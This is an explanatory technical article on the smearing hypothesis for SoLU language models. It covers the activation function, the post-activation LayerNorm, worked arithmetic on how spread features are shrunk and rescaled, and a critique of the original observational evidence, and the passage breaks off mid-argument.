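# The smearing hypothesis in neural network interpretability, and the experiments that test it

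## Background: neurons, features and the SoLU activation function

SoLU (softmax linear unit) is an activation function for language models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic designed it in 2022 in the hope that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that many neurons did become easier to understand. They also raised the smearing hypothesis, the suspicion that some of the information that should have moved onto single neurons might survive as very small activations spread over many neurons, and that a later normalization step might scale those activations back up. A small hackathon study in 2023 looked for the effect directly in a one-layer model and found no compelling evidence for it.

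The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into something like readable programs. By 2022 the Anthropic group had done this for small models built only from attention layers. The group had had little success with MLP layers, the other main component of a language model, and SoLU was an attempt to make progress on them by changing the network itself.

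### What an MLP layer computes

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron; much of the literature says feed-forward network, or FFN) work on one position at a time. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the incoming vector $z$ into a longer one, an activation function $\phi$ transforms the result, and a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings it back to the original length:

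$$\text{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,z)$$

The activation function has to be nonlinear, because otherwise the layer's two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

A neuron is one coordinate of the long vector in the middle of the layer, just after the activation function. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses a model whose incoming vector $z$ has 768 entries and whose middle vector has 3,072, so each layer has 3,072 neurons. He writes the layer as a sum over its neurons. Neuron $u$ has a row of input weights $w_u$ and a column of output weights $c_u$. Its activation is the single number $a_u = \phi(w_u \cdot z)$, and it adds $a_u c_u$ to the residual stream. To understand a neuron, we therefore need to find out which inputs make $a_u$ large and how the model behaves differently when $a_u$ is large.

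Many current models use a slightly different, gated layer. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes the now standard form, in which the layer computes two expanded vectors, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result entry by entry with the other vector. A neuron in this layer is one coordinate of the product. SoLU models use the older, ungated layer.

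### Features, and why they might line up with neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is base64" (an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits). This definition is loose, but nobody has a precise one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a follow-up from much the same group. They lean towards one that ties features to the neurons of sufficiently large models, but warn against settling on a definition too early.

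They hold that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that when several features are present, the network adds up their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In a layer of four neurons, a feature with the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) is neuron-aligned, because the first neuron carries all of it. Another feature might have the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length but uses all four neurons equally, so it is called a spread feature.

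In much of a transformer, there is no reason to expect the first kind. If a vector passes only through matrix multiplications and additions, we can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next matrix. The model then has different coordinates but the same outputs, so the vector's individual coordinates have no special significance.

An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes matter. Interpretability researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis. A feature that lies on an axis gets its own nonlinearity, which makes training more likely to put features there. A privileged basis makes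 it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but Elhage and colleagues stress in the toy-model paper that it doesn't guarantee that features align with the axes.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, one neuron in a vision model responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

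Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one proposed explanation for it. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This is impossible if the features' directions are all perpendicular, since a plane, for example, has room for only two such directions. Many more fit if the directions can overlap a little, but then the features interfere, so when one is active, others look faintly active too. If most features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear activation function can filter out much of the noise. The network then behaves like a noisy version of a larger one. Since there are more features than neurons, at least some neurons have to respond to several features.

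A neuron can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but a rotation would align each feature with its own axis. (Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes.) A neuron may also represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see an entropy neuron respond both to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and conclude that it represented two unrelated concepts.

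The distinction matters for SoLU because the function penalizes directions spread across many neurons, whatever the reason for the spreading. If SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret, we can't tell from that alone whether superposition had made them hard to interpret.

### The SoLU function

The activation function that SoLU replaces is GELU, a common choice in transformers, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, so GELU multiplies each input by a kind of gate, and the gate depends on that input alone. Elhage and colleagues swapped the sigmoid for a softmax over the whole layer:

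$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x * \text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Now every gate depends on every neuron, and the gates sum to one. (SoLU is therefore not strictly an elementwise function, but it still singles out the neuron axes, so the argument about privileged bases still holds.) Three small vectors show the effect.

For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the softmax weights are about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02, so the output is roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and the large entries have almost eliminated the small ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays nearly unchanged, with a first entry of about 3.8. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), because four equal entries each get a softmax weight of ¼.

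The last vector was shorter to begin with, so a fairer comparison is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has length 4, like (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns it into (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1, while the concentrated vector keeps a length of about 3.8. A vector of length 4 therefore loses three quarters of its length when the activation is spread evenly over four neurons, but only about a twentieth when it is all in one.

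SoLU combines properties that its designers thought might reduce polysemanticity. Strongly active neurons suppress the others (called lateral inhibition in neuroscience), most outputs end up near zero, and large inputs are amplified more than linearly. For example, raising the first entry of (1, 0, 0, 0) from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.48 to 1.42. A feature can still be spread across several neurons, but SoLU makes its activations small. How much this harms the network depends on what happens to small activations afterwards.

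### The extra LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and that the loss was greater in larger models. A loss that large would probably deter companies from using SoLU, even if it made neurons easier to interpret. The researchers fixed the performance loss by adding an extra normalization step, a LayerNorm, between the SoLU function and the output matrix.

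Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation as a way to speed up training. It takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and a learned bias to each entry. Their formula has no safeguard against division by zero. Implementations add one, and PyTorch's *LayerNorm*, the version in a widely used software library, computes

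$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} * \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the entries of this one vector, $\gamma$ is the gain, $\beta$ the bias, and $\epsilon$ a small constant, by default 0.00001. Take the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) with a gain of one and a bias of zero. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation about 1.73, so the output is roughly (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The number that multiplies the centred vector, one divided by the standard deviation, is the LayerNorm scale factor, here about 0.58. The model computes it afresh for every token.

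Because layer normalization divides by the standard deviation, multiplying the whole input by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$. Ba and colleagues present this as an advantage of the method. It is awkward for SoLU, because layer normalization can restore a vector to full size after SoLU has shrunk it for being too spread out.

Transformers already contain LayerNorms, usually on the residual stream before each layer. The SoLU models add another that acts directly on the neurons, so the function they apply is $\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))$. "The activations" of such a layer could therefore mean the values before or after this extra LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues interpret the values before it, but the output matrix receives the values after it.

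With this addition the penalty disappeared. The group trained models from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), with and without SoLU, and converted the difference in loss into an equivalent difference in model size. Loss measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The SoLU models always performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The gap in loss was usually at most 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), out of a total of 1.6 to 3. On seven benchmark tasks, neither kind of model was consistently better, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions (TriviaQA). The group had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so the comparison was, if anything, slightly biased against it.

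Elhage and colleagues first added the LayerNorm on the intuition that it would fix the scale of the activations and help optimization. They later thought that at least part of the gain came from superposition passing through in small activations. The performance figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that was hard to train and then became easy to train would show the same drop and recovery.

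### Did the neurons become easier to interpret?

The main evidence that SoLU worked is a set of blinded human ratings. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, had one to two minutes per neuron to look at roughly 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. If a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, they marked the neuron interpretable. They saw neurons from both kinds of model in random order, without knowing which model each came from.

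For each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from its SoLU counterpart. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons passed, compared with about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

With 60 neurons on each side, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of roughly nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points that recurs at four model sizes. The gap at 64 layers is only nine points, which chance alone could produce, so it can't show whether a small benefit remained or the benefit disappeared. Elhage and colleagues say they don't know why the largest model gained less. One of their guesses is that its neurons represent subtler concepts that are hard to spot in two minutes.

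They also trained a control, a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and rated 60 of its neurons. Its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from the normalization alone. But its score was only around 12 points from either model's, and with a single sample of 60 neurons, that is too imprecise to show how much of the improvement comes from the normalization.

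The three raters also disagreed somewhat with each other. One passed about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. When they discussed the ratings afterwards, the first rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. A stricter standard might therefore make SoLU's advantage look larger, although this is based on one person's ratings.

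There is a more serious problem with the method, and Elhage and colleagues raised it themselves in a caveat that they added after publication. Strong firings show only whether a neuron is clean *when it fires strongly*. They had hoped that this would be a fair guide to its behaviour in general. Further experiments made them doubt it, above all where someone is designing a network so that its large activations come out clean, which is exactly what SoLU does. They point readers to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who examine examples from the whole range of activation strengths. A neuron could pass the two-minute test and still carry fragments of a hundred other features at low strength, which is where the smearing hypothesis puts them. (The SoLU paper does contain an informal look at weaker firings, before and after the LayerNorm, and the authors' suspicion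 rests partly on that.)

The ratings support the claim that SoLU models have more neurons whose strongest activations share an obvious theme. They don't show whether those neurons together account for what the layer does. Testing that requires tools that measure the model's output.

### Ablation and direct logit attribution

Ablation means replacing an activation with an uninformative value, running the model again, and measuring the change in the output or the loss. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, and ablating one neuron lowers this to 25%. The loss on that token rises by about 0.69 nats, from 0.69 to 1.39.

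Switching off a neuron can mean two things. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero; *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this to chosen neurons at nearly every token position and leaves the rest untouched. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's average over a dataset. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use mean ablation for their main results and note that zero ablation is simpler but may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. If a neuron's activation stays near 0.5 and carries information in small departures from that value, setting it to zero is a large and unusual change, and the resulting damage may have little to do with losing that information.

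Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much one component contributed directly to an output token's logit, and it needs only one run of the model. The residual stream is the sum of what each component added, and the final logits are a linear readout of it, apart from one last LayerNorm. Each logit can therefore be split into a sum of contributions from the components. A single neuron's contribution is its activation times a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the neuron's output column and the readout weights for that token. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 1.6 to the logit.

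*Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) applies DLA to an entire MLP layer. The model is a one-layer transformer that can output an "abort" token when the path it has been given contains an invalid step. Nearly all of the abort signal comes directly from the MLP. On paths with an invalid step, the abort logit averages 29.0, with the MLP contributing +29.6 and everything before it −0.68. When the researchers swap one node so that the last step becomes valid, the MLP's contribution drops to +1.5 and the total to 0.3.

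DLA suits one-layer models particularly well because, in these models, a neuron's direct effect is its only effect. In a deeper network, a neuron may also act through later layers, and DLA misses that part. Elhage and colleagues used this method to check a neuron that appeared to fire on base64 text. Its weights raised the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron.

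LayerNorm again complicates DLA because it is not linear, since its scale factor depends on the whole vector. The usual solution is to hold the factor at its value from the original run, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does for the final LayerNorm, so that the contributions add up. In an ablation, the model runs again and computes a new factor. A SoLU model also has an extra LayerNorm inside the MLP layer, so removing one neuron before it changes the contributions of all the others. Ablation and DLA can therefore give different results for the same neuron even in a one-layer model.

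## What the hypothesis claims, and the arithmetic behind it

The smearing hypothesis is a claim about what happens to a spread feature between the SoLU function and the output matrix. It has four parts:

1. Some of the features that a SoLU model uses are spread over many neurons.
2. SoLU shrinks the activations of those neurons to almost nothing.
3. The post-activation LayerNorm enlarges them again.
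4. The output matrix reads the enlarged values, and they affect the model's predictions enough to matter for its loss.

If a feature is spread, the shrinking and enlarging follow from arithmetic, although the enlarging also depends on some details. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models contain such features and whether their predictions depend on them. LayerNorm enlarges whatever it receives, so tiny activations that become large don't by themselves confirm the hypothesis. They could be noise that the output matrix removes.

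### From "smuggled" to "smeared"

The idea is older than the word "smearing". In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the extra LayerNorm lets superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations", and elsewhere they wrote of features that hide or slip through. They meant features that were never aligned with neurons. On this account, SoLU makes some features easier to interpret and others harder, because features spread across neurons are barely visible in the values before the LayerNorm.

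Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, later included the idea as problem 4.39 in a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. In his version, the model smears features across many dimensions so that the output is very small, and the LayerNorm then scales it up. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) took their hackathon experiments from that problem. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, they also credit the SoLU paper with the suggestion that features are "smeared out" across neurons.

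The new word slightly changed the meaning. In the original version, spread features are the ones that SoLU failed to move onto single neurons. In the later version, the model spreads features out to get around SoLU. Taken literally, the later version predicts that features are *more* spread out in a SoLU model than in an ordinary model trained on the same data. The original version and the four claims above require only that some features stay spread out.

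The SoLU paper's argument relies on LayerNorm's scale factor to do the enlarging. The model computes this factor afresh for each token, and the hackathon team measured it. Bagiński and colleagues mention the learned gain $\gamma$ as a possible mechanism. But after training, each neuron's gain is the same for every token, so it can't respond to a token on which SoLU has suppressed everything. The gain could boost a neuron permanently, but the output matrix can do that anyway.

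### A narrower claim than superposition

Elhage and colleagues also suspect that superposition occurs in networks generally, where only especially important features might get a neuron each. An ordinary GELU model could spread its features across neurons in this way, but they wouldn't be smeared, because no softmax shrinks them and no LayerNorm after the activation function restores them. Evidence that ordinary models spread their features therefore makes the first of the four claims more plausible, but has no direct bearing on the other three.

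Even in a SoLU model, superposition can occur without smearing, because several features could share a neuron and all activate it strongly. Anyone examining the neuron's strongest activations would notice the mixture, whereas a smeared feature wouldn't appear in them. Smearing can also occur without superposition, since a layer with enough neurons for all its features may still spread each one across several neurons.

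Elhage and colleagues describe the recovery in performance that came with the extra LayerNorm as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. The recovery supports superposition only if it came from smearing and not from easier training.

### How LayerNorm undoes the shrinking

Write $u = x * e^{x}$ for the vector that SoLU computes before it divides by the softmax denominator, and $S = \sum_j e^{x_j}$ for the denominator itself. Then $\text{SoLU}(x) = u/S$. The denominator is the same for every neuron, so dividing by it divides both the mean and the standard deviation of the vector by $S$. Leaving out the gain and bias, the extra LayerNorm therefore gives

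$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \frac{u/S - \mu_u/S}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2/S^2 + \epsilon}} = \frac{u - \mu_u}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \epsilon S^2}}$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $u$. If $\epsilon$ is zero, $S$ disappears from the formula, and what remains is

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x * e^{x})$$

Elhage and colleagues give this identity, without mentioning $\epsilon$, and conclude that a model with the activation $x * e^x$ would train identically. They add in a footnote that, ignoring "concerns about different numerics", one could train the exponential version to avoid the small overhead of the softmax and switch to SoLU afterwards.

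With $\epsilon$ at zero, shrinking a spread vector as a whole does nothing to discourage spreading. For small inputs, $x e^x$ is also close to $x$, so a pattern of small values roughly keeps its shape. The only remaining pressure against spreading comes from the exponential, which increases large entries much more than small ones within the same vector.

With a positive $\epsilon$, the denominator remains in the term $\epsilon S^2$, which is negligible when the standard deviation of the SoLU output is far above $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. When the standard deviation is far below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, LayerNorm hardly normalizes and just multiplies the centred vector by about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

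### An example with 2,048 neurons

The following example is calculated from the formulas, not measured on a trained model, and doesn't appear in any of the papers. Its dimensions are meant to match solu-1l, the public one-layer model that the hackathon team tested. The name of that model's repository, Nanda's *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*, indicates one layer and a residual stream 512 entries wide. In TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for studying language models, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig* sets the default number of neurons to four times the width, which makes 2,048, and the default $\epsilon$ to 0.00001. A configuration file on Hugging Face for an eight-layer SoLU model has the same ratio and $\epsilon$, so both values are probably right for solu-1l too.

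We compare two inputs to the activation function, each a vector with Euclidean norm 10. The concentrated input has 10 on one neuron and zero on the rest. The spread input has +0.221 on half of the neurons and −0.221 on the other half.

For the concentrated input, the active neuron contributes $e^{10}$, about 22,026, to the softmax denominator, and the other 2,047 neurons contribute 1 each. The active neuron's softmax weight is about 0.915, so its value after SoLU is 9.15. For the spread input, the denominator is about 2,098 and every weight is below 0.0006. The largest value after SoLU is 0.00013, and the length of the whole vector falls from 10 to 0.005.

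If $\epsilon$ is zero, LayerNorm removes this difference. It multiplies the concentrated vector by about 5 and the spread vector by about 9,300, so both have a length of about 45, the square root of 2,048. The spread vector is then +1 or −1 on every neuron.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, its square root is 0.00316, about 29 times the standard deviation of the spread vector. The scale factor can't exceed 1/0.00316, or about 316, so the spread vector reaches a length of only 1.5. The concentrated vector still reaches a length of 45.

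The length of the spread vector depends heavily on where the formula adds $\epsilon$. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026), which reproduces the library's code, shows $\epsilon$ added to the variance, before the square root. The formula that Bagiński and colleagues print adds it to the standard deviation, after the root, which would give the spread vector a length of about 41. They ran their experiments in TransformerLens, though, so 1.5 is the relevant figure.

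Spreading a feature over every neuron in the layer is an extreme case. The table shows what happens when an input of length 10 is spread over fewer neurons, with the other neurons at zero and $\epsilon$ at 0.00001.

| Neurons carrying the input | Input to each | Each after SoLU | Each after LayerNorm | Length of the whole vector after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.15 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.28 | 22 | 44 |
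| 16 | 2.5 | 0.014 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 0.0020 | 0.60 | 4.9 |
| 2,048 | ±0.221 | at most 0.00013 | ±0.034 | 1.5 |

LayerNorm almost fully restores a feature spread over four neurons, even though SoLU reduced each activation from 5 to 0.28. With 16 neurons, it restores about a third of the feature's full length, and this fraction falls rapidly as more neurons are added. If these settings are right for solu-1l, smearing is easiest over a moderate number of neurons.

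However, this depends on the other neurons being at zero, where each adds 1 to the softmax denominator. At −5, each would add less than 0.01. If the 16 neurons stay at 2.5 and the other 2,032 move from zero to −5, the denominator drops from about 2,227 to 209, each of the 16 neurons has a value of 0.15 after SoLU, and the length after LayerNorm rises from 16 to 44. Whether $\epsilon$ limits smearing in practice therefore depends on how large the softmax denominator usually is in a trained model. *Studying Learned Features in Language Models*, a list of research problems, includes the distributions of this denominator and the LayerNorm scale among its open questions.

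A short vector can still have a large effect, because the output matrix adds up the contributions of all the neurons. Suppose each neuron's output weights raise or lower some token's logit by 0.05 per unit of activation, with signs that match the spread pattern. With activations of ±0.034, each neuron contributes only 0.0017 to the logit, but 2,048 of them together contribute 3.5. The concentrated input, with an activation of 45 and the same weight of 0.05, contributes 2.3. So $\epsilon$ doesn't rule out smearing even in the most extreme case, but the output weights have to be coordinated across the whole layer to use the pattern.

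### What subtracting the mean removes

The spread input above has both positive and negative values because LayerNorm would erase a pattern with the same value on every neuron. It removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), rescales what is left to length 1, and multiplies it by the square root of the number of entries (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026, *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*). A vector whose entries are all equal has nothing left after the removal, so it becomes zero. The learned gain and bias can't bring it back, because they are the same for every token, while the subtracted mean differs between tokens.

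The SoLU paper illustrates a spread feature with the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). SoLU turns it into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and LayerNorm turns that into (0, 0, 0, 0), because LayerNorm can restore only a vector's variation around its mean and this vector has none.

The restriction weakens the hypothesis only slightly, since it excludes one direction out of 2,048. The alternating pattern of ±0.221 loses only its average, which SoLU introduced by shrinking the negative values more than the positive ones. Gupta and colleagues also found that, in most of the models they tested, the vectors entering a LayerNorm had almost no component along the uniform direction. But those vectors came from the residual stream of ordinary models. SoLU activations may behave differently, because a strongly active neuron has a positive value, which by itself raises the mean.

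### One strong neuron and the two tiers of features

The calculations so far assume that each token has only one active feature. In a real model, a token may have several at once, and some of them may be neuron-aligned. LayerNorm scales all of a token's activations by the same factor, so a single large activation determines how much LayerNorm enlarges the others.

Suppose the spread pattern of ±0.221 is present and one neuron also becomes active, with $\epsilon$ again set to zero to isolate the competition between them. Without the strong neuron, the pattern has a length of 45 after LayerNorm. When the neuron's input is 1.8, that length falls to 31. At 3 it is about 8, at 5 it is 0.6, and at 10 it is 0.002. The pattern has then practically vanished from the output, although the neurons that carry it received the same input throughout. With $\epsilon$ at 0.00001, the pattern's length starts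 at 1.5 instead of 45 but still ends at 0.002.

This arithmetic leads to what Elhage and colleagues call two tiers of features. Neuron-aligned features form the upper tier and dominate the activations whenever any of them is present. Features that aren't aligned with neurons form the lower tier. They have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active and LayerNorm scales up what SoLU suppressed. Bagiński and colleagues wonder whether models even benefit from the suppression, since a few very large activations could reduce the interference between overlapping features.

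The boundary between the tiers is gradual, as the figures for inputs of 1.8, 3 and 5 show, and a stronger spread pattern would withstand a stronger neuron. Suppression may also be more limited in large models. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs on several processors and applied the softmax and the LayerNorm separately to each block of neurons, so a strong neuron can suppress only the patterns in its own block. In informal experiments, dividing the neurons into blocks made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

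The two-tier account limits how much smearing can explain. If at least one neuron fires strongly on nearly every token, the lower tier seldom has any influence and can hardly explain why performance recovered. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many features in the lower tier are essential to the loss. For that to be true, either many tokens must lack a strongly active neuron, or the spread patterns must often be strong enough to compete with one.

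### What smearing predicts

The hypothesis predicts that the scale factor varies a great deal between tokens. In the example above, it is about 5 when one neuron is strongly active and about 316 when the activation is spread over the whole layer. (TransformerLens records the number that LayerNorm divides by, which is the reciprocal of the scale factor.) Little variation would count against the two-tier account, though high variation is much weaker evidence for it. *Studying Learned Features in Language Models* suggests that a distribution with two peaks would indicate monosemantic features, but a model could have clean neurons that fire on only some tokens without carrying any features in the small activations.

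Some signs of smearing should appear in single neurons. On tokens that have a smeared feature, a neuron that helps to carry it should be barely active before the LayerNorm and clearly active after it. A neuron's smaller activation on one token can even become larger than its activation on another. In the table's 16-neuron row, LayerNorm turns 0.014 into 4.0, but on a token where another neuron is strongly active and the scale factor is 5, it turns 0.5 into only about 2.5. So a neuron with a clear main theme should be active on more text unrelated to that theme after the LayerNorm than before it. The two sets of activations are easy to compare because TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* lists the values between SoLU and the LayerNorm as a separate kind of activation, called "mid". But noise enlarged by the LayerNorm would produce the same mixture, so the comparison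 can't show whether the model uses the unrelated activations.

A search for quiet neurons with large direct effects on the output can find a feature only if it is spread over few enough neurons. If 16 neurons carry the feature, each with a value of 4.0 after the LayerNorm, a neuron with a weight of 0.8 for some token would add 3.2 to that token's logit, despite an activation of only 0.014 before the LayerNorm. The search would find that neuron. If the feature is spread over all 2,048 neurons, the same weight would add only 0.027, and the search would find nothing, although the feature might still affect the prediction.

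Widely smeared features should therefore be detectable only in groups of neurons. The MLP layer as a whole should contribute a lot to some token's logit, even though no individual neuron does. Removing any one neuron should barely change the loss, but removing the whole pattern after the LayerNorm should raise it noticeably. Researchers should also be able to read the feature from the small activations taken together, even when they can't read it from any single neuron. Limiting the scale factor, so that LayerNorm enlarges weak vectors less, should raise the loss mainly on tokens without a strongly active neuron. If the small activations are only noise, removing them or limiting their enlargement should barely change the loss.

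## Observational evidence from the original SoLU models

Elhage and colleagues had two reasons to suspect that their own models smeared features. When they looked at text that only weakly activated a neuron, they found many examples that didn't fit the feature the neuron seemed to represent. The models' performance had also recovered when they added an extra LayerNorm, which let features spread across many neurons pass to later layers.

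### Comparing text before and after the LayerNorm

The blinded ratings used only each neuron's strongest firings. Elhage and colleagues also collected text examples at many levels of a neuron's activation, from barely active to very active, and compared those from before the extra LayerNorm with those from after it. Because the LayerNorm scale factor differs between tokens, an example that ranked low before the LayerNorm can rank much higher after it.

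The group looked at a variety of neurons and had the strong impression that those that had seemed interpretable had many more examples that didn't fit their apparent theme after the LayerNorm than before it, especially among the examples that activated them only slightly.

To check this a little more objectively, one author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they specify a body part. He sorted about a thousand examples, from before and after the LayerNorm, by whether they fitted that description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

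He did the sorting informally and not blind, so his expectations could have influenced the result, as the paper acknowledges. The group believed the effect anyway because it was so striking. They are probably right about this one neuron, because whether a passage contains the word "left" is a factual question, although phrases like "left the room" or "the right answer" leave some room for judgement.

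This evidence is harder to generalize from because the sorting covered a single neuron, and the paper gives no numbers for the others. There may also be a selection effect. The group looked at neurons that seemed interpretable, and they normally interpreted neurons by their values before the LayerNorm. Neurons picked because they look clean on one set of values will tend to look less clean on any other set. A random sample would have avoided this problem.

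### Hidden features or enlarged noise

Suppose the left/right neuron is also one of 50 neurons that together carry a smeared feature for recipes. Recipes would then be missing from its examples before the LayerNorm but appear among its weak examples afterwards. If the neuron helps carry many such features, its weak examples would become a mixture of unrelated texts, while its strongest examples would still fit the left/right feature. Elhage and colleagues say they would expect this pattern if LayerNorm were letting spread features through.

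But noise produces the same pattern. For example, a layer of 2,048 neurons might have no features except left/right. Every neuron's input is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, except that the left/right neuron gets an input of 5 on tokens about left and right. Before the LayerNorm, that neuron's value is about 0.33 on a left/right token and typically about 0.0001 on any other token, a ratio of roughly 3,000 to 1. After the LayerNorm, the two values are about 45 and 1. The neuron is now above 1 on about one unrelated token in seven, although no feature caused this. These figures are again calculated from the formulas, with $\epsilon$ at zero. An $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 would reduce the noise to about 0.03, but it would reduce an equally weak smeared feature just as much.

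Unrelated tokens are also far more numerous. If left/right tokens made up one in 2,000, and all of them but only one in 100 unrelated tokens reached some low level of activation, the unrelated tokens would still outnumber them there by about 20 to 1. Both explanations therefore predict that unrelated tokens will be concentrated at low activation, although this concentration looks like the most telling detail of the left/right study.

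LayerNorm makes noise hard to avoid. With $\epsilon$ at zero and a gain of one, it gives every token's activation vector the same length, so a layer can't make its activations small on a token where it has nothing useful to add. It can, however, produce activations that the output matrix maps to zero. In a layer the size of solu-1l's, that matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 512, so at least 1,536 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Purely random noise would on average have at least three quarters of its squared length in those dimensions.

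The rest of the network can also tolerate some of the noise that gets through. In *200 COP in MI*, the problem list that includes the smearing hypothesis, Nanda (2023) notes that small networks trained to use superposition mostly handle interference with a ReLU that rounds small activations down to zero. He also expects the softmax that turns logits into probabilities to be very good at removing noise.

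The left/right study divided examples only into those that fitted the theme and those that didn't. Sorting the misfits further would have helped. If they had fallen into recognisable groups, such as recipes and legal citations, unstructured noise would have been a poor explanation. But a lack of recognisable groups wouldn't have shown that the misfits were noise, since a neuron that helps to carry several hundred features would have misfits that look random to a human reader.

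Even recognisable groups wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron's weak activations. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes superposition as lossy compression, which represents more features but adds noise and interference between them. The left/right neuron might respond weakly to recipes only as a side effect, because the direction for recipes overlaps slightly with its own. Nanda would probably still call a neuron monosemantic if it fired very strongly for one feature and only a bit for many others. That convention seems reasonable for an ordinary model, but in a SoLU model "a bit" can mean 0.0001 before the LayerNorm and 1 after it.

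The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that neurons look cleaner in the values before the LayerNorm than in the values the output matrix receives. This matters to anyone interpreting a SoLU model, whatever the explanation. Later accounts sometimes go further. *Softmax Linear Units* presents the smuggling of features as a suspicion, but a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls it a phenomenon that SoLU reveals and states that the suppressed neurons have many features compressed into them, citing only the SoLU paper.

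### The argument from restored performance

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and adding the LayerNorm closed the gap. SoLU penalizes features spread across neurons, so the drop in performance presumably means that models rely on such features. The recovery seems to confirm this, because LayerNorm can restore those features.

But Elhage and colleagues originally added the LayerNorm to make training easier, and work on other transformers shows that this was a good reason.

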